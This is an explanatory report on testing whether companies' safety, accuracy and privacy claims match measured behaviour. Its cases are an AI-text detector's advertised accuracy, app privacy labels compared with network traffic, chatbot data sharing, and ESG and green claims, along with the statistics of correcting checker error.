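# How often AI companies' safety and fairness claims match what their products do, and which checks close the gap

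## What an assurance statement claims and how to test it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products publish statements about how safe, fair, accurate and private those products are. Buyers and regulators rely on these statements, but often only the company has checked them. Researchers, government agencies and journalists have started to test whether the products match the statements.

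In 2023 Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its tool could "predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, traced that figure in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), to a model that students in Norway had trained for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado's customers were mostly submitting marketing copy. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written samples was 74.5%, and the model recognised AI-written non-academic text only 53.2% of the time.

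The 98.3% figure is an assurance statement, a public claim by a company that its product or conduct meets some standard of safety, fairness, accuracy or privacy. It is also a self-report, meaning an assurance statement that no one outside the company has checked. The students' results are measured behaviour, which is what a product does when someone tests or observes it.

Companies' claims about their own products matter because buyers use them to decide what to buy. When the Canadian province of Ontario chose AI medical scribes (software that listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the notes), it relied heavily on the vendors' claims and did not require a live demonstration, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's (2026) account of the provincial audit. The institute is a Canadian think tank.

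### Four kinds of statement

Assurance statements come in four kinds, and each calls for a different test.

Some assurance statements describe how a product behaves. In January 2026, Elon Musk's social media company X announced that it had taken technical steps to stop "the Grok account", its chatbot's account on the platform, from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, DW reported. A tester can check a claim like this by sending requests and recording the results. Other statements give a measured quality, such as overall accuracy or an error rate for each group of users. Testing these requires examples with known answers, and testing a fairness claim requires enough examples from every group.

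Statements about data handling cover what a product collects and where the data goes. One example is an app store's privacy label, where a developer declares what data an app collects and why. A tester can compare the label with the traffic that leaves the phone. The remaining statements concern the company's process, such as how it trained a model, who reviewed it, and what it does before a release. Testers can rarely check these by prompting the product, so they need records or accounts from people who were there.

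One advertisement can contain several kinds of claim. Workado also claimed that its detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, which is a claim about process. That was wrong too, because the students had trained the model only on research abstracts.

### Writing a claim that a test can contradict

Workado called its checker "one of the most trusted in the industry" in the same advertisement. The FTC's complaint has a single count, which concerns the accuracy figure. No one could have tested the claim about trust, because Workado named no rivals and no way of measuring trust.

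A claim can be vague without being boastful. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announces a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17, promises "stronger built-in safety protections" without saying what they are stronger than. It describes homework reminders that "can recognize" a teenager trying to shortcut an assignment, which would be true if they did so once. It also describes safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content, which is a statement about the designers' intentions. The page also makes a testable claim, that the system automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18, or who states an age between 13 and 17, in the teen version.

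A testable claim specifies the behaviour, the population it covers, the conditions and a threshold. For example, "stronger protections" could become "on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, with default settings, the chatbot refuses requests for sexual roleplay in at least 99 of 100 attempts" (the numbers are invented). Workado's claim had a behaviour and a threshold, but its population was too broad. The FTC read the claim as covering all types of text from a range of AI programs (*Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order*, 2025). If Workado had written "research abstracts, written by people or by ChatGPT", the figure would have matched its evidence, but it would have sold fewer subscriptions to marketers.

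The claim must also name the product. After X announced its curbs, nine reporters prompted Grok for sexualised images of people who had not consented, and at times it still produced them (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). This contradicts X's announcement if "the Grok account" means Grok in general, as a reader might assume, but X's lawyers could say that the promise covered only one channel.

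*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive from normative claims about the most powerful AI models. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench", a public set of harmful requests, is descriptive, and an outsider can rerun the test given the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact model version. "Our model poses low risk to critical infrastructure" is normative because it depends on a judgment about how much risk counts as low, and no result can contradict it unless the company publishes that threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that claims have less evidence behind them as the stakes rise, and that the statements used to justify releasing a model are among the hardest to reproduce.

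Comparative claims, such as "safer than a human driver", need even more support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions data must meet to support one. The recorded event must be a valid measure of the quality claimed, and there must be a count of the opportunities for it to occur. The operating conditions and comparison group must match the claim. It also matters who records the events and how. The paper uses self-driving cars as its example. California required companies to report how often a human took over from the software, but companies tested on different roads in different ways, and the state never meant the reports as a ranking. Raw crash counts also mislead, because a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by the operator Waymo corrected for this by dividing by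 distance, though its result still depends on how the researchers built the human benchmark.

### The mismatch rate and how it misleads

The mismatch rate is the share of checked statements, or of checked products, where measured behaviour contradicts the statement. Three things can distort it.

A measured mismatch rate depends first on which items are tested. The FTC pursues companies it already has reason to suspect, so its cases don't show how common false claims are. The Reuters reporters were looking for circumstances in which Grok would misbehave, so a failure rate among their prompts would not be the rate among everyday requests. Vague statements distort the sample in the other direction, because testers can't check them. A company that publishes only vague statements is left out of the denominator and never adds a mismatch.

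The unit being counted matters just as much. In the Ontario audit, evaluators ran two simulated appointments through each of 20 approved AI scribes. All 20 products had at least one problem. Nine invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. The failure rate is therefore 100% if any problem counts, and 45% if only invention does. The C.D. Howe Institute, describing the same audit, puts incomplete documentation or omissions at 30%, whereas 17 of 20 products is 85%. The two figures presumably cover different omissions. None of these percentages is the share of individual notes that were wrong, which can't be calculated from the product counts.

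Product-level rates run so high because they count every product with at least one false statement. Suppose each product comes with 20 statements, and each statement has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a product has at least one false statement is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The headlines "64% of products make false claims" and "5% of claims are false" would describe the same data.

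Then there are errors by the checking tool. Many checks now use software to decide whether an output breaks a promise, and increasingly the software is an AI judge, a language model that marks another system's outputs as pass or fail. Two numbers describe such a tool. Sensitivity is the share of real mismatches that it flags. Specificity is the share of sound statements that it correctly passes. The rate it reports mixes real mismatches caught with sound statements wrongly flagged:

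observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 30% of statements as false, the corrected rate of false statements is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. At that rate, 250 of 1,000 statements are false and 750 are true. The tool flags 225 of the false statements and wrongly flags 75 of the true ones, for a total of 300, or 30%.

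With a less accurate checker, the measured rate can be far from the true one. If Workado's two figures, 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% of AI text caught, came from one test set split evenly between human and AI writing, the detector correctly passed about 96% of the human text. If a checker with those error rates flagged 30% of items, the estimated true rate would be about 53%.

The correction is undefined for a tool that does no better than guessing, because the tool's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the corrected figure is very unstable close to that point. The formula also gives a negative rate when the observed rate is below the tool's false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. With the 90% tool above, an observed rate of 5% is corrected to −6%.

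Low sensitivity does the most damage in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored agents handling customer transactions and caught roughly one in five kinds of defect. In the paper's illustrative calculation, a reported defect rate of 10% would mean a true rate between 29% and 56%. In one case the judge reported no defects, but with a judge that weak, only independent human checking can establish an upper limit on the true rate.

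The two error rates usually come from a set of examples that people have labelled by hand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a classifier that found 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments and rejected 91 of 94 non-matching ones. It then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the study had to assume that the error rates also held for those pairs. Anyone who calibrates a judge on one company's product and then runs it on another's makes the same assumption.

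### Why statement and product come apart

A mismatch between a company's claim and its product does not show that anyone lied, though some companies probably do lie. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms paid $930,000 in total to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". But a settlement does not establish what the firms knew.

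A company can make the same false claim out of ignorance. Workado neither built nor tested its model. It copied a number that was true of academic text and used it for a product aimed at marketers. The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time, so the charge doesn't depend on motive.

Ambiguous wording also produces mismatches, because the company and the tester can read the same line differently. For example, OpenAI made a promise about users who "state their age." Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13, and the accounts stayed in the adult version. This breaks the promise only if telling the chatbot counts as stating one's age. Even "accuracy" can be ambiguous. The complaint against Workado gives 74.5% as the accuracy on non-academic text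 and 53.2% as the share of AI-written text caught, while the FTC's press release gives 53% as the accuracy rate and describes the tool as no better than a coin toss.

Finally, the product may have changed since it was tested. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported an objection from Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, that the scribe evaluation in Ontario's audit was several years old and that better systems had since appeared. He may well be right about the newer systems, but favourable test results go out of date just as quickly. If a statement has no date or version number, readers can't tell which product it describes.

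Outside testing can show that a product does not match its assurance statement, but testing alone seldom shows which of these causes is responsible. That evidence is usually in the company's internal records.

### When an unchecked claim still carries information

Self-reports can be informative even before anyone checks them. Economists call a message that is free to send and that nobody can verify cheap talk. The founding analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), models an informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium the sender reports only a coarse category, and under the paper's assumptions the receiver gains more from the exchange the closer the two parties' interests are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later repaired part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

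In the standard example, a product's quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The buyer wants to act on the true quality, and the seller wants the buyer to act as if it were 0.1 higher. The buyer expects exaggeration, so a precise figure from the seller is not credible. The seller can credibly say only whether quality is above or below 0.3. If the seller wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message is credible and the buyer should ignore them all. The same is true of a seller who wants the buyer to think as highly of the product as possible, whatever its quality.

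Claims become somewhat informative again when sellers risk fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation for lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground. Sellers still exaggerate, and those with the best products cluster at the highest claims, so two sellers may both claim "98%" for quite different products. More modest claims still give the buyer some information.

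Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied a different situation, in which a seller can withhold information but cannot lie because buyers can verify whatever it discloses. If buyers assume that every silent seller is average, sellers who are better than average gain by showing proof. That lowers the average among the silent sellers, so the best of those show proof too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent and buyers can treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

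The chain breaks if proof is expensive, if sellers do not know their own quality, or if buyers fail to penalise silence. Workado had never tested its detector on the kind of text its customers used it on, so it had no proof to disclose. In Ontario, the buyers failed to penalise silence. The province approved 20 scribe vendors even though 11 had not submitted the third-party reports or security certification it asked for and five had left out required risk or privacy assessments, Canadian Healthcare Technology reported.

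## App privacy labels compared with what apps send

Every app in the major app stores is supposed to carry a privacy label, and the labels all list specific claims in the same format. Researchers can therefore test thousands of labels with one method, which they can't do with the loosely worded safety statements on most company websites.

### How a developer makes a label

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar "Data safety" section to its Play store in 2022. In both stores, the developer fills in a form. On Apple's form, the developer states whether the app uses data to track people, collects data linked to them, collects data not linked to them, or collects nothing. The developer then picks from six purposes, including analytics, third-party advertising and "app functionality", and for each one selects from 32 types of data, such as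 precise location or email address. The label for a game might show that it collects the device ID, linked to the user, for analytics.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) explain in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* that Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the phone and someone stores it for longer than it takes to answer the request. By this definition, a weather app that sends a location to fetch a forecast and keeps no copy has collected nothing. Developers must also declare data that goes to other companies through code built into the app, such as an advertising network's.

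Apple states that it has not verified the labels, according to *Lalaine* (2022), a study of iPhone apps. Koch and colleagues doubt that Apple even looks for contradictions within a label. They found 713 apps whose developers had declared the device ID "not linked" to the user, although that ID identifies the user's phone.

### Running an app and reading its traffic

To check a label, researchers install the app on a phone they control and route the phone's internet traffic through a computer that decrypts it. They then compare the data leaving the phone with the items on the label. *Lalaine* demonstrates this method on a large scale, using software of the same name built for the study.

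The researchers downloaded 366,685 iPhone apps, along with their labels and privacy policies, between October 2021 and April 2022. Running every app would have taken too long, so they first screened them with two programs. One searched each app's code for the iOS functions that return sensitive data such as the device ID or location. The other compared the app's label with its privacy policy. The researchers sampled 6,332 apps that either program had flagged and ran them on iPhones with Apple's restrictions removed. Of these apps, 5,102 ran properly and the rest crashed.

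Each app ran for three minutes while software read the screen, pressed buttons and filled in fields. Monitoring tools recorded the values that iOS gave the app and the traffic that the app sent. If the same value appeared in both, the app had sent it. The app of the conference organiser TED, for example, sent the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise one phone across many apps. To find data that does not come from iOS, such as a blood type that the user types in, the software searched the traffic for 197 keywords.

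The software also had to work out why the app was sending each item, because the privacy label lists purposes. The researchers marked the purpose of 2,958 pieces of traffic by hand and trained a classifier on them, using clues such as who owned the receiving server and which code made the request. When they checked 1,000 of its later predictions by hand, 94.3% were right.

The final step compares each pair of data item and purpose with the label. *Lalaine* defines three types of mismatch. Suppose an app sends the device ID for both analytics and advertising:

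- Neglect disclosure: the label does not list the device ID at all.
- Contrary disclosure: the label lists the device ID, but for the wrong purpose, such as app functionality.
- Inadequate disclosure: the label lists the device ID for analytics and leaves out advertising.

The software found at least one mismatch in 3,423 of the 5,102 apps (67%). The most common type was neglect, where the label leaves out a data item, in 3,281 apps. Contrary disclosure, where the label gives a wrong purpose, appeared in 1,628 apps, and inadequate disclosure, where the stated purpose is incomplete, appeared in 677. Many apps had more than one type, and only 142 had a wrong or incomplete purpose without also leaving out a data item. Contrary disclosure may matter more to users than its count suggests. The developers of 347 apps had declared "app functionality" as the purpose of data that the apps used for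 advertising, and people are more willing to share data for app functionality than for advertising.

The researchers also tested their own tool. Four students used 100 randomly chosen apps by hand until they thought they had seen every screen. Of the 81 apps that worked, 64 (79%) had a mismatch. On the same apps, the tool caught about 61% of the mismatches the students had found, and about 89% of the mismatches it reported were real. It missed the others mainly because it could not get past login pages and had only three minutes. Correcting for checker errors as described earlier would therefore probably raise the 67% figure.

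### Why studies of the same question found 16%, 67% and 81%

Koch and colleagues published their traffic test in the same year as *Lalaine* and got a much lower figure, with at least 276 of 1,687 apps (16%) sending data that their labels did not cover. They took the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories of the German App Store and removed duplicates. They then put "honey data" on a phone, 18 recognisable values such as a made-up device name and Wi-Fi network name, and gave the apps permission to read them. Finally, they opened each app for a minute without touching it.

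Two years later, in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues tested almost 5,000 Android apps by having software operate them automatically. They found that 81% misrepresented their data collection and sharing in Google's Data safety section.

The most recent test of apps on an Apple platform covers the Vision Pro, a headset released in 2024. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, could not install monitoring software on the headset, so they built a motor that pressed its buttons and a small device that acted as a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. They ran 324 apps for 20 minutes each and found violations in 188 of them (58%). That count includes apps whose privacy policy or "privacy manifest", a file that Apple's review software can read, was wrong even if the label was right.

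| Study | Apps tested | How the apps ran | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 popular iPhone apps | One minute, untouched | 16% |
| *Lalaine* | 5,102 screened iPhone apps | Three minutes, automated use | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Almost 5,000 Android apps | Automated use | 81% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 324 Vision Pro apps | 20 minutes, automated use | 58% (label, policy or manifest) |

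Part of the gap comes from which apps each study counts. Koch's sample included 641 apps that had no label to contradict, because Apple asked for one only when a developer next updated the app, and another 30 whose status the researchers could not find. Among the 1,016 apps with labels, the rate is 27%. Similarly, 77 of the 324 headset apps sent no traffic, and the rate among the other 247 is 76%.

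Apps also send many more requests when they are in use. Xiong and colleagues ran 50 apps twice for the same length of time, once with automated use and once untouched. The apps sent 1,276 distinct requests in use and 405 untouched. One app, Broadcasts, sent 238 requests in use and one while idle. Opening an app for a minute and watching, as Koch's team did, will miss most of what it sends, and the team calls its own result a lower bound.

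The studies also counted different things. Koch's team searched only for the values they had planted, in unencoded form, and found five of the 18, while *Lalaine* covered the full range of Apple's data items. Many of the violations Koch's team found involved the version number of the phone's operating system, which few users would think of as private. More seriously, 70 apps tried to send the advertising identifier without declaring it for tracking, and eight of those had labels declaring that they collected no data. The Android study used a different form with different definitions, so the gap between 67% and 81% does not show that Android developers are less honest than iOS developers.

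*Lalaine* also screened out apps that didn't use sensitive iOS functions and whose labels didn't conflict with their privacy policies. By the group sizes given in the paper, that removed about 200,000 of the 366,685 apps. If all of those had accurate labels, the share of inaccurate labels across the whole collection would be closer to 30%. Some of them surely had inaccurate labels, so the true figure in 2022 probably lay between 30% and the 79% that the students found by hand.

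In all of these tests, researchers can see data leave the phone but can't see whether the company stores it, and Apple's definition of collection depends on storage. A developer could reply that a server used the data and discarded it, which is plausible for a location sent to fetch a weather forecast but less plausible for an identifier sent to an advertising network.

### Comparing a label with a privacy policy

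Running apps is slow, so many studies instead use software to compare the label with the text of the app's privacy policy. The developer writes both documents, so both may be wrong even when they agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison can't show which.

The Mozilla Foundation made this comparison by hand for 40 of the most popular Android apps. CPO Magazine's *Mozilla Says Data Safety Labels for Android Apps Mostly False or Misleading* lists the grades: six apps were "OK", 15 needed improvement, 16 were "poor" and three had not filled in the form. The magazine combines the "poor" apps with those that needed improvement to report that almost 80% of labels were false or misleading. Later researchers cite the same study as finding significant discrepancies in nearly 40%, which counts only the "poor" apps.

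Mozilla's method can overstate discrepancies, because a privacy policy often covers everything a company makes, while a label covers one app. A policy that mentions location because one product uses it will seem to contradict the label of every product that doesn't. This explains only a small part of the gap found in *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026), which compared policies and labels for 7,770 Android games, each with over a million installs. It found discrepancies in about 53% of the games and in 61% of 1,711 other apps. About 65% of the games shared a policy with another game. Combining the labels of all the games under each shared policy increased the share of the policy's data items that the labels covered by only about nine percentage points for collection and seven for sharing.

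Policies can also overstate what an app collects. Silva and colleagues found many data items in policies that had no trace in the label or the app's code, and suggest that developers write broad policies to obtain blanket consent and limit their liability. In *Honesty is the Best Policy*, Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024) compared labels and policies for 474,669 iPhone apps and found that 97% of the apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy indicating otherwise. Some of those labels are surely false, but some of the policies are templates that describe data the app never collects, so the 97% can't be read as the share of labels that are false.

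In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun, Bello and colleagues (2026) compared the privacy labels and policies of 6,051 Android apps in more detail. For each app, they checked whether the label and the policy agreed on the collection and sharing of 14 categories of data, such as location and financial information. The two disagreed on 33.1% of the entries for collection and 31.1% of those for sharing. Over 90% of apps had at least one category of collected data that the policy disclosed but the label left out.

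The two-thirds agreement overstates how closely labels match privacy policies, because most apps don't touch most categories of data and the two documents often match only in leaving a category blank. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sources agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. Part of the disagreement over sharing depends on how Khatun and colleagues read vague policies. When a policy had only a line such as "we may share your information", they assumed that it covered everything the app collected, although they report that other readings did not change the overall pattern. They also note that a disagreement doesn't prove the label false.

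*Lalaine* covers both apps' documents and their traffic, so its data can test how useful it is to compare privacy labels with privacy policies. Among apps whose label and policy agreed, about 64% sent data that the label left out. Among apps that used the same sensitive functions but whose label and policy disagreed, about 57% did. These shares are approximate because the paper's group counts do not add up exactly to its totals. In that sample, a label that matched the policy was no more likely to match what the app sent. Often the developer had left the same data out of both the label and the policy.

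A third approach is to read the app's code without running it. Silva and colleagues did this for about 5,000 games and estimated that privacy policies disclose 66.8% of the apps' potential accesses to sensitive data, while labels disclose 36.4%. These figures are not mismatch rates, because code that can read a location may never run, and data that stays on the phone does not count as collected.

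The same caution applies to *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden, 2024). They read the labels of 70 apps and analysed the code of 20, and concluded that the messaging app Signal under-reported the data it collects and Instagram over-reported. But they counted data as collected if the app requested it on screen, read it from the phone or had permission to read it, so an app that keeps data on the device can appear to under-report. Still, a developer can make a label inaccurate by declaring too much, as they concluded Instagram had.

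### Why labels are wrong

The most common cause of mismatches is code that the developer did not write. Most apps include software development kits (SDKs), ready-made packages from other companies that show adverts, count users or send notifications. These SDKs send data to their makers, and the app's developer is responsible for declaring it. In *Lalaine*'s sample, third parties received 97% of the undeclared data in games and 81% in education apps, two categories many children use.

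Developers who try to label their apps accurately often rely on the SDK vendor's guide. *Lalaine* found such guides for 18 of the 30 most popular SDKs and compared each with what the SDK sent. Nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to use. The guide for Flurry, an analytics SDK, did not tell developers to declare location, yet Flurry collected precise location from 76 apps. AppsFlyer's guide described its location data as coarse, but the researchers saw exact GPS coordinates going to its server. They think AppsFlyer may have misunderstood Apple's definition, which counts coordinates with three or more decimal places as precise. Facebook's guide was the vague one, because it put "may" before every kind of data. Of 908 apps that used Facebook's SDK, 694 did not declare what it collected.

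Xiong and colleagues contacted the developers of 119 headset apps in which they had found violations, and ten replied. Four had based their labels on the SDK vendor's documents. Two agreed to correct or clarify their labels. Apple also received the findings and reproduced them.

Other replies from those developers suggest that the label's categories are vague. One argued that "usage data" on the label covered a device ID that the app sent to an analytics company, though Apple requires developers to list a device ID by name. Another asked what "browsing" meant. Google's form has a larger gap, because developers don't have to declare data as "shared" if it goes to a "service provider" that handles it only on their behalf. Khatun and colleagues describe the video app MX Player, whose policy covers analytics and advertising partners, including Google and Facebook. Its label can still read "No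 data shared with third parties" if the developer treats all these partners as service providers. Under Google's rules, however, companies that combine data from several customers to build advertising profiles don't count as service providers.

Some developers do not fill in the label themselves. Small businesses often buy automatically generated apps from app-building services. *Lalaine* found 15 mismatched apps from one such service, Appy Pie, and all 15 had the label "Data Not Collected". One of them, for a beauty clinic, sent the user's precise location and an identifier to a server that Appy Pie owned.

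Third-party code explains only some of the discrepancies. Arkalakis and colleagues traced them to the app's own code in 41% of cases. *Lalaine* describes a trade union's app that sent fields for social security numbers and employee IDs to OneSignal, a notification service. OneSignal receives such data only if the developer writes code to send it, so this developer must have known. *Lalaine* also reports that 169 apps passed sensitive data to outside servers by opening the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules do not require a declaration. The app of a Brazilian bank, Banco ABC Brasil, passed on the user's precise location this way, and the web page then sent it to nine other domains.

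None of these studies can show how many false labels are deliberate. The faulty guides suggest that many are honest mistakes, but honest mistakes should sometimes lead developers to declare too much, and the traffic studies mostly find that they declare too little. Advertising depends on the undeclared data, and an incomplete label has few consequences for the developer.

### GPTs, chatbots and mental-health apps

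Most AI chatbots are also available as websites, which have no privacy label. For the website versions, the main statement testers can check against the product is the privacy policy, which is longer and vaguer than a label.

Researchers first looked at custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up for particular tasks. Many of these use "Actions", which send data from the conversation to another company's service. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) used a language model to classify the data that Actions collect and compare it with their privacy policies. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 parameters (fields in a request, such as an email address or a search term) they use to call outside services. About 35%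 of the parameters allowed the GPT to share sensitive or identifying data, and only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies disclosed the data completely.

That result is much worse than those from traffic studies of phone apps, but the standard is stricter. A policy fails if it leaves out any one of the fields, even though a field that could carry personal data will not do so in every conversation. Some GPT creators had published no policy, or one that was plainly wrong, and the researchers found that many misunderstood their responsibilities.

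In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They opened a new account on each chatbot's website and typed "pregnancy test near me". They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the account's name and email address, and anything that identified the conversation, as well as encoded and scrambled versions of each.

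Seventeen of the 20 shared information with at least one third party, and 15 sent a third party the conversation's web address or identifier. An advertising company can use an identifier to connect several visits to the same chat, but the identifier reveals what the user wrote only if anyone with the link can open the conversation.

Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent Microsoft the user's exact prompt and readable parts of the answer. They used Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what appears on a page, including the conversation, so that the site's owner can watch the visit later. Several chatbots put words from the prompt in the title of the web page, which other companies' code on the page then collected. Kimi's titles reached Google's advertising service, and those of Claude and Manus reached Intercom, which supplies customer-support chat windows.

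Sharing data with a third party is a mismatch only if it contradicts the policy. On the study's project page, Jazlan and colleagues compare the traffic with the policies. All 20 policies mention general data practices, but only eight list specific recipients. The policies of the three services that sent conversations to Microsoft list neither Microsoft nor Clarity. If only those three count as clear mismatches, the rate is 15%. The other policies that list no specific recipients are hard to contradict, because a phrase such as "analytics partners" covers almost any company.

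One claim that held up well was that the private or temporary modes some chatbots offer give extra privacy. The researchers tested this mode in ten services and found no conversation text or identifying information going to a third party. Contacts with third parties, counted as pairs of chatbot and outside domain, fell from 178 to 13, but the first figure covers all 20 chatbots and the second only those ten. The test used a single prompt in the Chrome browser and did not include the companies' phone apps.

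Its method also misses some tracking because the researchers sorted traffic by who owns the receiving address. Microsoft's Copilot uses Clarity as well but sends the data through Copilot's own address, and Gemini sends data to Google Analytics, which Google owns, so neither counts as sharing with a third party. A company could get a cleaner result by routing its trackers' traffic through its own domain.

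Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, studied 25 Android mental-health apps for therapy, mood tracking and AI companionship in July and August 2026. They looked for tracking code in each app, monitored its traffic and compared both with its privacy policy. Twenty-four of the apps contained at least one tracker that the policy did not name. Of the 20 apps that the researchers could use fully, 18 had policies that left out at least half of the trackers. Talkie, an AI companion app with over ten million installs, contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none of them.

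These numbers partly measure how specific the policies are. European privacy law allows a company to disclose either the recipients of personal data or just their categories, so a policy that refers to "advertising partners" without naming them may be legal and true. Georgiou and colleagues warn against reading the gaps as evidence of deliberate misconduct. But a person who tells an app about a trauma or suicidal thoughts can't judge the risk from a phrase like "advertising partners".

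The study also covered which outside AI companies receive what users write. Fourteen of the 25 policies disclose that a third party's AI processes user data. Five name the provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other nine use terms like "AI services". Traffic analysis does little to identify the provider. The researchers could not decrypt traffic from 12 of the 20 apps, so for those they could see where data went but not what it contained. When an app sends a message to its own server, which then passes it to an AI company, the traffic from the phone shows only the first step. If such an app's policy names no provider, neither the user nor an outside tester can find out which company received the conversation.

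## Environmental and social claims compared with company records

Researchers can check a privacy label by running the app, but examining a product won't settle whether a company is cutting pollution, treating its workers well or investing responsibly. Investors call claims about such conduct environmental, social and governance (ESG) claims, and researchers have compared them with outside records for more than 25 years. Much of what AI companies say about themselves takes similar forms, such as voluntary pledges, codes of practice and self-written reports.

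### How companies make ESG claims and what can contradict them

Many environmental, social and governance (ESG) claims start in a company's own sustainability report, where the company chooses most of the figures. Rating firms such as MSCI combine these reports with news coverage and other data into ESG scores, which investors use to pick shares.

Researchers can check companies' claims about their conduct against Violation Tracker, a database run by the US non-profit Good Jobs First. It lists penalties from more than 50 US federal agencies for offences such as unsafe workplaces, unpaid wages and illegal pollution. It includes only offences that an agency found and punished, so a company may have a clean record because no agency inspected it.

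US factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals must report their releases every year to the Toxic Release Inventory, a public Environmental Protection Agency database. The factories work out these figures themselves rather than having an outsider measure the releases. But every plant above the threshold has to report in the same way, and a company cannot lawfully leave out its worst site.

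When asset managers label an investment fund "ESG" or "sustainable", researchers can look up which shares the fund holds and check those companies' records. They can check claims on packaging and in advertisements, such as "100% recycled", against certificates, supplier records or tests of the material.

Carbon credits are the hardest to check. Each credit certifies that a project, such as one protecting a forest, has kept one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere or removed it. The number of credits depends on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If the developer overstates how many trees loggers would have cut down, the project earns credits for reductions that never happened. Satellite images can show that the forest is still standing but not that it was in danger, so a good check compares it with similar forests that had no project. Probst and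 colleagues reviewed studies of this kind in 2024 and concluded that most of the credits covered did not represent real reductions.

### Green claims on products

The most quoted figure on green claims comes from *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). The researchers randomly selected 1,305 products on web shops and 1,616 advertisements across 15 countries, and 35% of this sample made an explicit environmental claim in words or with a logo. Screeners judged, from quick personal impressions, that 23% of the sample contained at least one claim that was unclear, ambiguous, inaccurate or hard to verify. By that standard, about two-thirds of the pages and advertisements that made an explicit claim had a problem.

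Legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims. They judged 80 (53%) potentially misleading because they were unclear, inaccurate or unsupported by evidence. The researchers had given priority to claims that the screeners had already found misleading, and they preferred claims outside official schemes such as the EU organic logo, so the 53% is not the share of misleading claims on the market. The European Commission's *Green claims* page nevertheless states that "53% of green claims give vague, misleading or unfounded information".

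The 53% of claims found misleading also includes both false and vague claims. The experts found 47 of the 150 claims inaccurate. One detergent maker advertised bottles of 100% recycled plastic, while its own website put the figure at 50%. Another company said its refrigerator was in the highest energy class when a higher one existed. But 12 of the 80 misleading claims were accurate and backed by evidence, and were misleading only because they were vague. Experts sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the clarity of very similar claims.

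Claims could also pass more easily because the experts had no technical training and accepted evidence from the producer's own website. McGuinn and colleagues compared 31 of the claims with detailed EU rules for calculating a product's environmental footprint, and found two that the experts had passed but that might be misleading under those rules. The experts also passed a pasta advertised as "100% climate-compensated" because the producer explained and documented the claim online. They failed a coffee with a similar claim because they could find no information on how the compensation had been verified. They did not test whether the emission cuts behind either claim had happened.

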